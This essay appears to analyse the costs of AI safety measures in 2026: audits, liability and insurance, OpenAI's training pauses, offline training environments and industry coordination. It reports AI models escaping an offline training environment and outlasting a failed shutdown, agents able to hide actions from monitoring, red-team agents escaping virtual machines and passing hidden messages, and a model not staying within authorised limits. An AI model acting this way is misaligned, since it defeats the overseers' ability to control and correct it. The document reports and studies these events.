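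METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows why the terms of an audit matter. METR took no payment from OpenAI, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, for its experiments. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report, but METR says OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, apart from removals disclosed in the report. METR also says it worried that the investigation might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this influenced some of its decisions about drafting and redactions, though it stands by its findings. An auditor with a legal right of access would have less reason to worry about whether companies would invite it in.

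In a separate pilot review, METR and Redwood found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its commercial safeguards, but the reviewers had not checked the fixes, so outsiders have to rely on the company's word.

Insurance deals with a different weakness in liability, which is that some owners can't pay. Suppose the outsiders' expected loss of 15 comes from a 1% chance of a loss of 1,500. A start-up with only 300 can't lose more than that, so it would count its own expected loss as 3 and still make the connection. If the law required it to insure against the full loss, it would have to pay a premium of at least 15 before connecting anything. An insurer would also want to inspect its safeguards and might charge less for good ones.

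But insurers base prices on past claims, and there are few for AI agents. They also prefer accidents that happen independently, as most house fires do. If thousands of companies use the same model, one fault could cause thousands of claims in a week. Insurers might refuse to cover the worst cases, or charge so much that even careful companies could not afford to connect useful agents.

### What OpenAI stopped, and for how long

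No company has published a full account of what it loses by disconnecting its AI, but the pauses of 2026 provide some evidence. They began soon after OpenAI discovered its part in the July attack. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company stopped research with its most advanced models wherever they could run code or use tools with a route to the internet. The company soon restored a limited way to run code, then reviewed the remaining work case by case.

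OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. When it announced this on 18 August, its largest planned training run was still on hold, although smaller runs and tests continued. The large run resumed on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). OpenAI said the security work had caused "great cost and delays", but gave no figures.

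By a rough calculation, a short pause does not put a company far behind. Cunningham and colleagues estimated that training methods become about three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a company that made no progress for two weeks while its rivals continued as normal would fall about 4% behind on this measure. OpenAI stopped only some of its work, so it probably lost less. A longer pause, however, could also delay new products and put revenue at risk.

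The permanent safeguards may cost more than the pause did. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing used by the work it monitors. Over a year, that equals 2.4 months of the work's computing, or about five times what the work would have used during a two-week pause. The figure varies widely between kinds of work and does not apply to everything the company does, but it suggests that a developer would save more money by cutting back on monitoring than by refusing to pause.

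The September pause started with another escape on 20 September, when a model in training got out of an environment that was supposed to be offline and contacted an outside chatbot. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown system failed and the model continued for another two and a half hours, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). Knight Capital's staff had similar trouble stopping a faulty trading system in 2012.

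OpenAI responded by halting work that involved tools on its most capable models. It resumed this training on 1 October, no more than 11 days later.

### Training without the live internet

OpenAI resumed training on the condition that its most advanced models would have no access to the live internet. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* calls the replacement an "offline world", a large collection of saved web pages and simulated websites where agents can still browse, search and use applications. The agents can communicate only with agents that OpenAI has authorised them to contact.

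Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of its own agents try to break out. They found ways to escape individual virtual machines and pass messages between tasks that should have been separate. They found no route to the internet that they could easily use without the monitors noticing, according to the company's statement in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026). OpenAI has set aside computing power to continue these attacks. The results are now part of its safety cases, the written arguments staff use to decide whether training is secure enough to go ahead.

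The tests also showed how hard it is to limit agents to a few connections. After July, OpenAI had left some open for purposes such as logging and checking identities. In almost every one of these services, its agents found weaknesses that gave them limited internet access. Each connection probably seemed safe enough on its own, but an agent could get online through a weakness in any one of them.

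People who worked on these systems had expected disconnection to be difficult. An anonymous security engineer at OpenAI wrote in September that training requires many kinds of tools and resources, and that thousands of researchers build and change the environments. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that cutting AI data centres off from the internet would in effect mean moving research teams into them, in Iowa or elsewhere. He doubted that the safety benefit would justify the burden for one company acting alone. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026) reports both views.

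OpenAI went ahead anyway within weeks of the September escape. It now says that training and most testing don't need the live internet. This weakens Adler's objection, because a company did decide that the burden was worth bearing alone, though only after two public failures.

A model should still learn much about using tools from an offline copy, just as AlphaGo improved by playing simulated games against itself. An agent can learn to find a pair of shoes and fill in an order form on a saved copy of a shop's website, but it can't learn there what happens when the real site changes or the shop sells out halfway through the order. If this makes agents noticeably worse at real tasks, OpenAI will be under pressure to restore access. The company says it will do so once better safeguards justify it, but Engadget notes that it has not said what those safeguards would be.

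### The model that OpenAI held back

OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra affected its customers more directly. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI had planned to release the model in October, but that in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, confirmed that the company was holding the model back and said that its new safety requirements were slowing releases.

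By 19 November, however, OpenAI's *Changelog* page listed a guide to using the company's latest model, GPT-6.2. If GPT-6.2 replaced GPT-6.1 Astra, customers waited at most about seven weeks longer than planned. Holding back one model was therefore a real cost to OpenAI, but did not stop the company from selling newer ones.

Anthropic also paused some work. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it said it had halted outside cybersecurity tests and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. It began to restrict its newest models' access to the live internet about two weeks before OpenAI announced its own policy, and neither company seems to have waited for the other to agree.

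### Can rivals hold back together?

Short pauses and offline training turned out to be manageable for a company acting alone. A longer slowdown would be harder, because rivals could use the time to get ahead. Suppose two developers each choose between moving fast and holding back. The numbers below measure how well each does, after allowing for accidents.

| | B holds back | B moves fast |
|---|---|---|
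| A holds back | A gets 6, B gets 6 | A gets 1, B gets 9 |
| A moves fast | A gets 9, B gets 1 | A gets 4, B gets 4 |

A does better by moving fast whatever B does, getting 9 instead of 6 if B holds back and 4 instead of 1 if B moves fast. The same is true for B, so both move fast and get 4, although both would prefer to hold back and get 6. This is a prisoner's dilemma. In this example, a penalty of more than 3 for moving fast would solve it by making holding back the better choice for each developer. It is harder to find someone who can detect a violation and impose the penalty.

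Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that independent evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic promised to take the first step alone. The news agency ANI reported in September 2026 that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed with Amodei about the pace and promised to match the commitment on evaluators.

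Evaluators are the easiest part to accept, because a company can let them in without giving up its lead. They could discover an escape like the one in July much sooner and check whether rivals are keeping their promises. But they can't slow anyone down unless somebody acts on what they find.

Coordinating the pace would do more to solve the dilemma, but it faces stronger objections. An agreement between leading sellers to delay new products looks like a cartel, and competition law might forbid it unless a government approved. It would also tend to protect the companies already ahead. Amodei runs one of them, so his rivals have some reason to be suspicious, even if his concern about the danger is sincere. An agreement among American companies would leave out developers in other countries, which is why he included international cooperation, the slowest of his three steps.

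Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. ETV Bharat reported in September 2026 that he pointed to Meta's own decision to delay a model called Muse over safety and security concerns. The delay shows that companies sometimes hold back without an agreement. But his argument is stronger for dangers to Meta itself than for harm to outsiders such as Hugging Face's users, because a company deciding alone has little reason to consider their losses.

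On 29 September, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed an accord more modest than what Amodei had proposed. It calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. The Associated Press described it as a promise to "self-police" AI development. Because so many leading American companies signed, each has little reason to worry that an auditor will burden it alone.

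But the accord is voluntary, and NDTV Profit reported that nobody can enforce it in court. In the example above, it adds no penalty beyond embarrassment and doesn't make the company compensate outsiders, so a connection that is worth 8 to its owner and costs everyone else 15 is still worth making for the owner. An auditor chosen and paid by the company may also hesitate to report bad news. The accord could still be useful if auditors publish their findings, because customers, insurers and courts could then compare each company's conduct with its promises.

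Rival companies may find it easier to agree to train AI systems offline than to agree on how fast to develop them. An inspector can check whether a training system is offline by trying to find a route to the internet, as OpenAI's agents did, whereas companies could argue for years about the right pace. Offline training also lets every company continue its research, so each gives up less by joining. Such an agreement would have reduced the danger from the September escape, but not the danger from agents that customers connect to their own email and bank accounts after a model's release.
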